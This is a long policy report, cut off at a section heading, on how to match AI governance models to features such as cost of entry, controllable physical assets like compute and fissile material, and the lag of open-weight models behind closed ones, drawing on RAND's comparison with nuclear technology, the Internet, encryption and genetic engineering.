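# Choosing a governance model from a technology's features: cost of entry, control of physical assets, breadth of risk, sector and shared interests

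## What it means to match governance to a technology

Technology governance covers the rules for developing and using a technology and the means of getting people to follow them. It takes different forms. Under a 1968 treaty, inspectors from an international agency visit nuclear plants in countries that have renounced nuclear weapons. Engineers and companies agree, without a treaty, on the standards for carrying Internet traffic. In the 1970s, biologists suspended some of their own experiments with DNA until they had worked out, with lawyers and officials present, how to continue safely. Each of these is a governance model, an arrangement that settles who makes the rules for a technology, who checks whether others follow them, and who acts when they do not.

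People who want rules for artificial intelligence (AI) tend to start from a model they already know. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) lists three early cases. In 2023, Sam Altman, chief executive of the AI company OpenAI, suggested a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. Mozilla published a joint statement that year calling for openness, transparency and broad access. These principles are close to the norms of the Internet's designers, although the statement does not mention the Internet. The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit, called for a pause on the largest AI experiments, as biologists had once done for their own experiments.

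All three ideas were still under discussion in 2026. Altman repeated the IAEA comparison at a summit in New Delhi in February, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OpenAI's Altman Says World 'Urgently' Needs AI Regulation* (2026). Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, made the same comparison in September, when Norway and Finland proposed an institution to set standards and help check that parties keep an agreement (Anews, *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development*, 2026). For the distributed approach, Brookings' *Network architecture for global AI policy* recommends expanding the existing range of institutions and standards bodies rather than consolidating them. The idea of a moratorium has softened. Kumari's *AI slow down* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, wants to pace development without halting it, and that President Trump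 opposes any slowdown while China is competing.

Each proposal rests on an assumption about what AI is like. An inspectorate needs something to inspect, at a manageable number of sites. Open, standards-based governance is tolerable where mistakes do limited damage. A moratorium needs researchers who agree on the danger, and Vermeer notes that many signatories of the 2023 letter promptly ignored it. When these assumptions go unstated, as they often do, discussion stalls, because two people reasoning by analogy can favor opposite institutions and then can argue only about whose analogy is better.

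An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) does better because it gives reasons for rejecting the nuclear comparison. Nuclear weapons were state programmes with identifiable facilities and verifiable tests, whereas private firms develop advanced AI on commercial infrastructure that already spans the world. The piece recommends the international rules on financial crime as a model instead. People may disagree, but they can now argue about things they can check, such as whether there are facilities to find and who owns them. Matching governance to a technology means asking such questions first and then choosing the institution.

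*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear domain. Critics of such work point out that AI is a general-purpose technology, digital and hard to detect, and that private companies lead its development. Hatz replies that much of the comparison's value doesn't depend on close similarity, because nuclear history provides a vocabulary for describing rivalry between states, warnings about plans that failed, and evidence that governments once took very ambitious proposals seriously. This is a good reason to study the nuclear case but a much weaker reason to copy the IAEA, since transferring an institution requires the two technologies to be alike in the respects that made it work.

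### The RAND comparison

Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, an American non-profit research organisation, tried to identify those respects. His study, which RAND published on 19 August 2024, compares AI with nuclear technology, the Internet, encryption products and genetic engineering. He chose these four mainly because influential people were already proposing to borrow from their governance, but also because they differ in important ways and so offer a wider range of lessons. This is a sensible way to pick cases for a policy debate, but it ties the sample to the debate of 2023. The four do not include banking, aviation or shipping, which several of the 2026 proposals are modelled on.

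Vermeer names seven respects in which the technologies vary:

- the resources that an actor needs in order to compete in developing the technology, here called resource intensity;
- whether its uses lie mainly in the public or the private sector;
- the security risks it poses;
- how far people agree on those risks;
- whether it depends on physical assets that someone can control;
- whether it can foster a community of shared interests, meaning a group of developers or states that agree on a risk and each gain from limiting it together;
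- whether public or private governance is best suited to it.

The last item differs from the others because it looks more like the answer than a piece of evidence. Each criterion appears in at least one of the four histories, and Vermeer does not present the list as exhaustive.

The study's central table lists a shorter set of features. In it, "dual use" means having both civilian and military applications.

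| Technology | Risks to security or safety | Dual use | Costly or difficult to compete in developing it | Physical assets that someone can control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear technology | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Internet | No | Yes | Less so over time | Yes |
| Encryption products | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Genetic engineering | Yes | No* | No | Yes |

*\* Vermeer's footnote: the entry reflects biotechnology policy at the time of the Asilomar Conference (the biologists' meeting of 1975). Threats, perceptions of threat and the technology itself have changed since then, so any lessons from this case need careful qualification.*

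Genetic engineering is marked "No" for dual use because Vermeer considers only recombinant DNA (sequences that combine segments from different organisms) and the editing of human embryos. Vermeer leaves out synthetic biology and weapons development because an international prohibition already covers biological weapons. The Internet is marked "No" for security risks because, according to Vermeer, nobody foresaw serious risks to human safety or national security when it began. Both entries describe a technology at the time its governance took shape, and a reader might well fill them in differently today.

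No single feature explains why the four technologies ended up with such different governance. Nuclear technology and the Internet are both dual use and both have physical assets that a government could control, yet inspectors monitor nuclear technology while a community of volunteer engineers governs the Internet. Nuclear technology and genetic engineering are both dangerous and both involve physical items that can be locked away, but they differ in cost. Vermeer therefore relies on combinations of features, and the study presents its advice about AI as three scenarios.

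In the first scenario, AI threatens serious and broad harm, takes substantial resources to acquire and use, and involves physical assets that outsiders can monitor and control. Elements of nuclear governance may then be useful, including something like an IAEA for AI. Vermeer attaches two conditions. The parties must agree that they need to avoid certain risks, which is unlikely if the risks are speculative or ambiguous. The agency should also assure other countries that they can enjoy the benefits of AI without building their own research infrastructure. Vermeer concedes in a footnote that the features in this scenario could also describe automated vehicles, which shows how loosely a short list of features can fit. The important feature in Vermeer's account is that governments weigh military advantage and human safety heavily compared with the commercial benefits.

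In the second scenario, AI poses minimal risks to government interests and especially to human safety. The precedent is the Internet. Governments might fund research with little commercial backing, step in on matters such as privacy or biased decisions, and ideally leave the rest to private communities that set standards by consensus. This approach depends on whether the private sector can form such communities.

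The third case is difficult because AI is cheap to develop but still dangerous. Governments will be tempted to impose strict controls, but Vermeer cites encryption as a reason to hesitate. American export controls hurt domestic companies, and determined users obtained strong encryption anyway. Hardware controls may fail in the same way if people can eventually build dangerous models on ordinary computers. Vermeer instead suggests following the example of genetic engineering, with trusted bodies such as the US National Academies turning researchers' shared norms into guidelines, and perhaps an international organisation like the World Health Organization. The weakness of this model is that people may never agree, especially where the dispute is ethical as well as technical.

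### Who makes, checks and enforces the rules

Vermeer discusses public governance, private governance and partnerships between the two. This report divides the range into international, market-based and hybrid governance. "Market-based" is this report's term for the private-led end, not the RAND study's. The three differ in who makes the rules, who checks compliance and who enforces the rules.

In international governance, states agree on the rules, usually by treaty, and often set up a common body to check compliance. Enforcement stays largely with the states. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the standard example, states without nuclear weapons promise not to develop them and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return, they receive help with civilian nuclear energy. Accascina (2026), in *UN Approaching AI From Wrong Side*, stresses that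 the IAEA works inside the facilities that handle nuclear material, and complains that the United Nations has no comparable presence where companies build frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, sketches a similar arrangement for AI. An agency would harmonise and monitor national rules, a "Secure Chips Agreement" would play the role of the NPT, and access to advanced AI chips would be the reward for taking part.

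Such a regime needs states that agree on the danger, something to count or inspect, and a benefit for states that hold back. Even then, there are limits to what it can require of the strongest states. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) points out that the IAEA's monitoring applies largely to regional powers and that great powers have not accepted anything so invasive. It also finds no clear example of major powers restricting a powerful military technology for which they had no ready substitute. These findings give serious reason to doubt that an IAEA for AI would bind the United States and China, which lead in AI.

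International governance does not have to involve inspectors in private buildings. Trager (2026), in *Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, the Greek version of an article for Foreign Affairs, describes how the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) deals with money laundering. The G7 countries created it in 1989 with a short paragraph in a summit declaration. It assesses whether a country's laws and regulators are adequate, without sending inspectors to banks, and lists the countries that fail. Banks often then stop doing business in the places on its blacklist. Membership has grown from 16 to 40, and about 200 jurisdictions have committed to its standards. Trager would build an AI standards body the same way, and Trager, Harack and Reuel (2023) had earlier proposed certifying jurisdictions and withholding specialised hardware from those without a certificate. For this model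 to succeed, members must control some trade that other countries cannot do without, which is a different condition from the IAEA's.

At the market-based end, companies and standards bodies write the rules, while customers, auditors, investors and insurers do much of the checking. A company that falls short may lose contracts, face higher premiums or have to pay damages in court. Government supports the arrangement without running it. *AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025), which studies insurance, auditing, procurement and due diligence as ways to govern AI, gives an example from commercial property. When insurers raised premiums on buildings in places prone to natural disasters, owners made improvements such as new roofs to negotiate better rates, without an inspector having to order the work.

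Tomei and colleagues also supply a formula that helps to show when this works. An investor's risk-adjusted value for an AI project is

RAV = E(X) − λσ(X)

where E(X) is the average return the investor expects, σ(X) is the standard deviation of that return, a measure of how widely outcomes vary, and λ expresses how much the investor dislikes the variation. Harm to outsiders does not enter E(X) unless someone deliberately includes it. Suppose that a product has an expected return of $10 million and a standard deviation of $4 million, and that λ is 0.5. The company values it at $8 million. Suppose further that the product has a 1 per cent chance of doing $1 billion of damage to strangers. The expected damage is $10 million, enough to wipe out the expected return, yet the company's figure is still $8 million. If the company had to pay for the damage in full, its expected return would fall to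 zero, the standard deviation would rise to about $100 million, and the value would drop to roughly minus $50 million. It would then abandon the product or make it safer.

Market-based governance needs those who cause harm to suffer its consequences, and outsiders to know enough about the product to price the risk. Neither condition is assured for AI. *Frontier AI Auditing (2026)* warns that market forces may be too weak where nobody prices the harm to others, and reports that some insurers are moving to exclude AI-related harm from their policies, though others now sell cover for it. Tomei and colleagues do not claim that markets alone can protect the public. The Internet also belongs at this end of the range, although its engineers rely more on consensus about technical standards than on prices, and so need a community willing to keep its agreements.

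In hybrid governance, public authorities and private or scientific bodies share the work of making, checking or enforcing rules. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), for example, is a private agency that regulates American brokers using hard enforcement powers delegated by the state. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a similar body to test AI. Leading AI firms would fund it, independent technical experts would run it, and companies would submit new models for up to 30 days of review, according to the Los Angeles Times' *DeepMind chief urges Washington to back global AI watchdog* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Demis Hassabis has a plan to harness AI safely* reports that Hassabis wants the scheme to start as voluntary and expects it to become mandatory.

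A hybrid needs a body that both sides trust and, in most cases, some public power in reserve. Professional disapproval is enough to enforce rules only in favourable circumstances. Emery-Xu and colleagues say that governance below the level of the state works best where there is agreement on its ends and where the pursuit of profit or security does not outweigh the fear of social sanction. The White House accord of September 2026 is hard to classify. Government convened it and six technology companies signed it, as in a hybrid, but Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026) notes that the commitments are voluntary and have no formal enforcement mechanism. In enforcement, the accord is therefore close to the private-led end.

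Ordinary national law usually becomes part of a hybrid model, because legislators rely on technical standards that industry has helped to write. Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024) describes three layers that AI needs together: industry standards, domestic regulation that builds on them, and international governance for matters that cross borders. After a workshop with experts on six international bodies, Microsoft's staff concluded that it is more useful to ask which functions AI governance requires, such as monitoring severe risks, setting common standards or building scientific consensus, than to look for one best institution to copy. They draw on different institutions for different functions. Microsoft sells AI and has an interest in the outcome, but the point is sound. The three models are ways of arranging particular tasks, so a country may reasonably choose one for controlling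 chip exports and another for testing medical software.

### Deciding what to judge

Whether AI is costly, dangerous or controllable depends on which AI is meant. Vermeer argues that AI is not a monolithic technology, even when the study is limited to generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. Different implementations have different users, costs, benefits and risks. Nabil, in *Global AI Governance and the United Nations*, argues that because of this variety, a single global agency is unlikely to deal with all of AI's problems effectively.

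Vermeer advises matching each category of AI to its own precedent, provided that AI research and development can be effectively separated in this way. Emery-Xu and colleagues observe that almost all modern AI systems rest on the same set of techniques, so any sufficiently capable system is likely to have both civilian and military uses. If the same model can write advertising copy and help plan a cyberattack, regulators cannot class it as either harmless and suited to Internet-style governance or dangerous and in need of inspection. It may still be possible to draw the separation elsewhere, such as at the chips, the terms of access or the particular application.

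The same feared harm may call for different governance models, depending on which technology is assessed. Suppose the fear is that AI could help someone make a biological weapon. One could assess the chips used to train models, which are physical objects with a narrow supply chain. One could instead assess a trained model that its developer keeps on its own servers, which is digital but which users can reach only through the company. A third option is an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. *Who Can Say No? (2026)* points out that once the weights are public, there is no company in which to place a supervisor. Finally, one could assess the DNA that the weapon-maker would have to order, which a private initiative mentioned by Emery-Xu and colleagues proposes to screen. These four technologies differ in cost of entry and control of physical assets,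 so the governance model may differ too.

The stage at which rules apply also matters. Emery-Xu and colleagues distinguish the development of a technology, its proliferation to new holders and its deployment. Training a model takes vastly more computing power than running it, so far fewer actors can build a leading system than can operate one, and rules on development have fewer actors to reach. People who consider AI very dangerous tend to favour early intervention for this reason, and because it leaves later safeguards in place if the first one fails. Rules that work at one stage may not cover another at all. *Beyond Training (2026)* considers obligations on companies that rent out computing power, such as identifying their customers. In principle these could cover running models as well as training them, but a regime that relied only on the large cloud providers would leave open-weight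 models ungoverned.

The term "frontier model" can be defined in more than one way. Earlier American and European proposals used the amount of computing power that went into training as a rough guide to which models need oversight. Hassabis would instead count a model as frontier if it passes certain thresholds on a set of benchmarks, standard tests of what a model can do, and he sees it as a merit that this rule treats academic and open models the same as any other. The two definitions can select different models. A threshold in computing power selects models that took a great many chips to train, so starting from it partly assumes the answers to the questions about cost and physical assets. A threshold in capability also covers a model that was trained cheaply, if it is good enough. Whether anybody can train such a model depends on what it costs to compete, which has to be settled by evidence.

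## Measuring the resources needed to compete

Cost of entry matters to governance mainly because it determines how many actors must be restrained. If only three organisations can afford to develop a technology, their leaders can meet in one room, but if fifty can, an agreement that misses one of them may be worth little. Suppose each actor has a 98 per cent chance of keeping to a restriction in a given year, independently of the others. The probability that all of them keep to it is 0.98³, or about 94 per cent, for three actors and 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36 per cent, for fifty. Real governments and companies watch one another, so their decisions are not independent, but it is still harder to keep a large group to an agreement.

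Expensive projects are also harder to hide, since the money goes into buildings, electricity and staff. But technologies tend to get cheaper, so a high cost of entry only supports a restriction for a limited time. An agreement among the four richest developers, for example, works until a fifth, poorer one can afford to do the same work on its own. An assessment should therefore measure both the current cost of entry and how fast it is falling.

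People who call AI expensive and people who call it cheap are often both right, because they mean different costs. The cost of being first is what the first developer pays to reach a capability, including failed attempts. The cost of reproduction is what a later developer pays to reach it, knowing that it is possible and often roughly how. The running cost is what a user pays for each use. For example, a company may spend a billion dollars finding and testing a new drug, a generic manufacturer can copy it for a small fraction of that, and a patient may pay a few dollars for a pill.

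The relevant cost depends on the rule. For a rule about who may develop the next frontier model, it is the cost of being first. For a rule meant to keep an existing capability away from criminals, it is the cost of reproducing that capability while the model stays private, and the cost of running the model once somebody has published or stolen the weights. Stating the cost as an amount, a date and a kind of buyer, rather than as "high", lets other people check the estimate. An example is "about $100 million to reproduce in December 2026, within reach of most governments and many large companies".

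### How the cost of nuclear weapons fell

The Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, cost about $2 billion, or roughly $35 billion in today's money. It employed about 130,000 people at its peak. Part of the money went to pursuing several ways of making bomb material at once, because nobody knew which would work.

Much of the effort went into enriching uranium, which means raising the share of the isotope that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Milan's *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025) reproduces a description by R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT, of one wartime enrichment plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. The plant employed some 12,000 people, covered 44 acres under one roof, and by 1945 used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. Kemp compares it with the gas centrifuge, a fast-spinning machine that separates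 the isotopes. By the 1960s, a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a centrifuge plant that made enough material for one bomb a year. It would fit in a school cafeteria and run on one diesel generator. Kemp puts its price in 2014 at as little as $20 million.

The two plants are not equivalent, because Oak Ridge used an unproven method at wartime speed, while the centrifuge plant is tiny by comparison and its owner would still have to design and build a weapon. Even so, the contrast gives a fair idea of how much less it can cost to reproduce a technology than to develop it first. Rivals did not have to wait for centrifuges, either. Vermeer recalls that some American policymakers expected to keep their monopoly indefinitely, but the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, helped by espionage. Hatz cites the philosopher Toby Ord's account of how Soviet spying undermined the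 Manhattan Project's security.

Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, argues that nearly all states can now build a basic centrifuge without foreign help or materials that export controls could withhold. The evidence is mostly historical. According to MIT News' *3 Questions*, Kemp's study covered 21 centrifuge programmes and included interviews with technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran. Kemp concluded that the technical barrier slowly disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports Kemp's finding that 14 countries acquired centrifuges with minimal technical and human resources. American officials and contractors had recognised the danger more than fifty years earlier. National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012) describes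 a declassified report in which a contractor judged that a small secret plant "would not be too difficult" to build.

Vermeer counts dozens of countries able to make or acquire nuclear weapons and only ten that have done so. If that count is right, inability does not explain why so few states have built the bomb. Kemp explains the restraint mainly by motive. Italy and Sweden, for example, developed centrifuges but did not go on to build weapons. Kemp told MIT News that most such states seem satisfied with having the option, and value their economic and security ties with countries that oppose proliferation more than they value a bomb. Kemp concludes that policy should pay more attention to the threats and the desire for status that make states want nuclear weapons, but would keep export controls, which still hinder high-performance centrifuges and other routes to a bomb.

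Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, largely agrees. His *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation* gives a slightly different count, 13 of 20 states that built enrichment facilities without outside help, and credits the Non-Proliferation Treaty with much of the restraint. Soon after Kemp's article appeared, he counted only nine states suspected of secret nuclear work after joining the treaty. All but two of them chose or were persuaded to stop well short of a weapon.

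There is also evidence that technology spreads less easily than its price suggests. In *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, the political scientist Alexander Montgomery examines the network of A.Q. Khan, the Pakistani engineer who supplied centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Montgomery points out that Khan had stolen incomplete plans for a design that its European owner had abandoned. The plans also lacked tacit knowledge, the practical understanding that engineers gain by doing the work and cannot easily write down. By Kemp's own estimate, Pakistan's eventual design took six years, compared with an average of two for the simpler machines that countries developed themselves. Because Khan's customers all used the same parts, intelligence agencies could trace the parts to the programmes. Montgomery concludes that the spread of this technology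 slowed proliferation.

Montgomery shows that copying a complicated design can take longer than working out a simple one, but this corrects Kemp less than it seems to, because the two-year average for simple designs supports Kemp's claim that they are easy. Montgomery is more persuasive in arguing that a competent programme needs organisation as well as money and drawings. Kemp accepts that Libya, and possibly Iraq, failed because they lacked this organisation. Kemp's 14 countries all tried and succeeded, so they are weak evidence of what a typical developing country could do.

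An assessment of resource intensity should specify a date, because the cost of competing can change. Vermeer's table gives a single "Yes" for the cost of competing in nuclear technology, which was plainly right for 1945 but is doubtful for uranium enrichment after about 1980. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty survived the change because most of its members had reasons to stay other than being unable to build a bomb. If an agreement relies on high costs alone, its members have no such reasons to stay when the costs fall.

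### Building, copying and running AI models

Being first in AI is expensive and getting more so. In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, Ben Cottier and colleagues (2024) estimated that the cost of the chips and energy for the largest training runs had grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016. They calculated that the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027 if the trend continued.

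Company spending has risen faster than that. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to *Our latest work*, a list of findings from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. Its spending on compute is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. At the latest rate, Anthropic spends close to $40 billion a year, somewhat more than the entire Manhattan Project cost in today's money. This covers computing for customers as well as for training and research, so it is far more than the price of one model. It is a better guide to what an organisation must spend to stay among the leaders, which also have to pay for experiments, failed runs and work on the next model.

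Matching an existing AI model's performance gets cheaper over time, while building a leading model gets more expensive. Researchers keep finding better model designs, training methods and data, so later developers need less computing power to reach the same level. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with an uncertainty range of about 5 to 14 months.

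Take a capability that costs $100 million to train in December 2026, and assume that the cost falls in proportion to the computing power needed. If the cost halves every h months, then after t months it is

C(t) = $100 million × 2^(−t/h)

Setting C(t) to $1 million gives t = h × log₂(100), or about 6.6 halvings. The table shows the result for the central estimate and both ends of the range.

| Cost halves every | Yearly fall | Time until $1 million | Date |
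|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 5.3-fold | 33 months | September 2029 |
| 8 months | 2.8-fold | 53 months | May 2031 |
| 14 months | 1.8-fold | 93 months | September 2034 |

The earliest and latest dates are five years apart, which is a reason not to base a policy on the middle row. The example assumes that the price of computing power stays constant. If it fell by a quarter each year, the central date would come nearly a year earlier, in mid-2030. Ho and colleagues' data stop in 2023, and the rate may have changed since. The calculation leaves out salaries, which can be a large part of the cost. A competitor may also spend less by using distillation, which means training a new model on the outputs of an existing one.

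Running costs have fallen faster still. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year, based on what users pay to have a model answer the questions. On one test of PhD-level science, the price of scoring 75 per cent fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents less than 18 months later. Because the 13-fold figure describes running costs, it is a poor guide to what a competitor would pay to train an equivalent model. Using it in the formula above would wrongly bring the cost of the $100 million capability down to $1 million in under two years, more than two and a half years sooner than the central estimate.

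Even as a measure of running cost, the 13-fold figure is an average over very different cases. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one set of estimates ranging from 10-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level of performance. It also cites a study that found prices fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark and only 3.23-fold on another. Mozilla's figures, reported in Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*, show a slower fall. The price of performance comparable to GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, fell from about $20 to $0.40 per million tokens (the small units of text that models process) in three years, or about 3.7-fold a year. An assessor should look for a price on the task that matters for the risk in question, and use the general average only when there is none.

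Some tests of AI models on cyberattacks report prices, and these are low enough that the cost of running a model would stop hardly anyone. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has models try to break into a simulated company network. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that a long attempt cost roughly $85 with two of Anthropic's closed models, an estimated $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro, which also got less far into the network. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a test closer to real use. The open-weight GLM 5.3 took security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users, and turned them into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

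### How far open-weight models trail

The worked example assumes that each actor who wants a capability must pay to train a model. But once one developer has paid to train an open-weight model, everyone else can use it without paying to reproduce it. For actors who would never have had $100 million, or even $1 million, the important interval is the time between the first closed model with a capability and the first open-weight model that matches it.

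HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* describes how Sebastian Raschka, an engineer who works on language models, measured how far open-weight models released between May 2024 and December 2026 trailed closed ones. For each open-weight model, Raschka counted the days between a closed model reaching the same score and the developer publishing the weights. Raschka used the same fixed index throughout so that old and new models could be compared. Most open-weight models were between two and six months behind on the day of release. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B trailed by 71 days, DeepSeek-R1 by 130, Amazon's Ergo by 175, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, from China, by 64.

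The lag also grows between open-weight releases. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model, and a closed model had reached its score 93 days before that date. The same model can therefore be described as two months or three months behind, depending on the day. These examples also don't show the lag narrowing steadily, since Llama 3.1, from 2024, was almost as close as Kimi K3.1 Pro.

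Other measurements mostly give a somewhat longer lag. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months between January and May 2026 on its general capabilities index. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports Mozilla's estimate of about 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks models can complete. Mozilla campaigns for open models, but its figure is close to Epoch AI's. In cybersecurity, AISI measured a lag of four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten through most of 2025, and Epoch AI put it at six to seven months in October.

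How far open models appear to lag depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of roughly four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on those with secret questions, probably because developers can tune their models, on purpose or not, to tests they have seen. For a dangerous capability, a private test is therefore a better guide than a public one, and a test in the relevant field is better than a general index.

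Downloading an open model is free, but running the best ones at home is not practical. Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and Tom's Hardware reports that one widely used program for running it calls for at least eight of Nvidia's GB300 chips. A criminal group could rent such hardware, but a teenager with a gaming computer would have to use a smaller model. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best open models that fit on a single consumer graphics chip trail the frontier by a year or less. New capabilities therefore become available in stages, first to organisations that own or can rent servers and some months later to almost anyone.

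The cost of reproducing a capability is therefore a poor guide to when it will spread. In the worked example, the price takes more than four years to fall to $1 million, while at the present lag a free equivalent would appear within a year. The capability spreads sooner because a rich developer decides to publish. Some developers want to do so. HeadTopics quotes Jie Tang, co-founder of the Chinese company Z.ai, as saying that cutting-edge capabilities should be open to everyone as widely as possible. Kemp's point about motives applies here too, because several companies can afford to train a strong model, and whether the public gets the weights depends on what they want.

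### The adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, calls the interval between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". Toner argues that, because of the falling costs described above, many others will later be able to do whatever the leaders can do today, so trying to keep a capability in a few hands for ever is unrealistic and would require very intrusive controls. But the buffer gives everybody else advance notice, and Toner would use that time to prepare, for instance by strengthening defences against the coming misuse.

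AISI similarly treats the gap in cyber capabilities as time for defenders with the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers have an equally good model without safeguards. By the estimates above, defenders have between four and seven months. That can be enough for a software company to fix a flaw, which may take only days, though its customers may take much longer to install the fix. It is too short for hospitals and water utilities to replace equipment or for a new vaccine factory to be built, since these take years. Preparation for such protections would have to begin before the capability appears, based on a forecast.

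According to Hatz, Ord drew a gloomier conclusion from the nuclear case. Even with security as tight as that at Los Alamos, where the Manhattan Project designed its bombs, the key ideas would leak and rival teams would stay close behind. Developers who put off safety research until they were about to build very powerful AI would have almost no time for it. Toner is concerned with society's defences and Ord with making the AI itself safe, but both tasks have to be done before others catch up.

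The past lag may also be a poor guide to how long followers will take to match the next capability. AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open-weight models will match the large jumps in cyber ability that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. Followers could take longer than before to copy a jump that depends on an enormous training run, or less time if it depends on a simple idea.

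The length of the buffer depends on costs, but also on what the developer does with a model before selling it. Most lag estimates count from the date a closed model goes on sale. If the developer first gives access only to network defenders for three months, they gain three months to prepare, even though no competitor has slowed down. If the developer instead keeps the model secret and uses it only internally during that time, nobody outside can prepare.

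## Testing whether physical assets can be controlled

How long a capability stays in a few hands depends partly on whether anyone can withhold what followers need in order to catch up. Vermeer's table has one column for this, physical assets that someone can control, and it gives the same "Yes" for nuclear technology and the Internet. That is too little to go on for a decision about inspectors or export licences. It helps to split the question into five:

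- Can outsiders find the asset?
- Can they count it accurately enough to notice when some goes missing?
- Can somebody withhold it from a particular user?
- Do few suppliers make it?
- Is there a substitute that would do the same job?

An asset can pass some of these tests and fail others. Cars are easy to find and count because they carry number plates, but so many people sell them that no government could stop one determined buyer. The results also depend on how much of the asset is needed to cause harm, since a check that would reveal a missing tonne may not reveal a missing kilogram.

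### Fissile material

Nuclear inspectors had to settle how much material matters before they could decide how often to visit a plant. The IAEA calls this amount a "significant quantity", roughly the amount of nuclear material at which the possibility of making a bomb cannot be ruled out. It is 8 kilograms for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium (at least 20 per cent uranium-235), 25 kilograms of uranium-235. The agency also estimates how long a state would need to turn each material into finished metal components, and it aims to detect a diversion within a set time.

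| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb components | Traditional detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same, as oxides or other unirradiated compounds | the same | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same, inside irradiated fuel | the same | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

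The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* reproduces the agency's guidance that detection time should roughly match conversion time. In the first two rows, detection time is longer, so a state that had already built and tested everything else could finish its components before the month allowed for detection ended.

The quantities are also open to dispute. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, points out that people often mistake them for the minimum needed for a weapon, and that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms for plutonium, while the IAEA uses 8. If the IAEA adopted the lower figure, it would have to inspect about twice as often, and Moore describes the agency as chronically underfunded. The IAEA's figure therefore reflects both physics and how much inspection member states will pay for.

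Even so, fissile material does well on most of the five questions. Plant operators record it by weight, and inspectors check the records against their own measurements. Inspectors also use seals and cameras, because the IAEA expects cheating. Its list of concealment methods includes dummy fuel assemblies, falsified shipping records, and material borrowed from another plant for an inspection. A bomb-maker has no substitute for plutonium or enriched uranium. But secret plants are hard to find and the number of suppliers is hard to limit, since most states could build the small centrifuge plant that Kemp describes. Fissile material, the best case in the historical record, therefore passes strongly on counting and substitutes but doubtfully on the rest.

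### Four properties claimed for compute

For AI, the leading candidate for a controllable asset is compute, the computing power used to train and run models. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that it is easier to govern than the other technical inputs, data and algorithms, which people can share at almost no cost. They claim four properties for it:

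- **Detectability.** Large-scale AI work often takes thousands of specialised chips in a big data centre that consumes a great deal of power.
- **Excludability.** Chips are physical objects, so a supplier or government can keep them from someone.
- **Quantifiability.** People can measure, report and verify computing power.
- **A concentrated supply chain.** A very small number of companies dominate chip design, chip fabrication and the making of the most advanced fabrication machines.

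These properties correspond to the first four of the five questions. Sastry and colleagues do not include substitutes among the properties, but they discuss several under the risks of the approach. Several of the paper's authors worked at OpenAI, and in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a summary of the paper, Heim, Anderljung and colleagues say that suspicion for that reason is healthy. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 makes it possible to test each claim regardless of who made it.

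### What a training run looks like from outside

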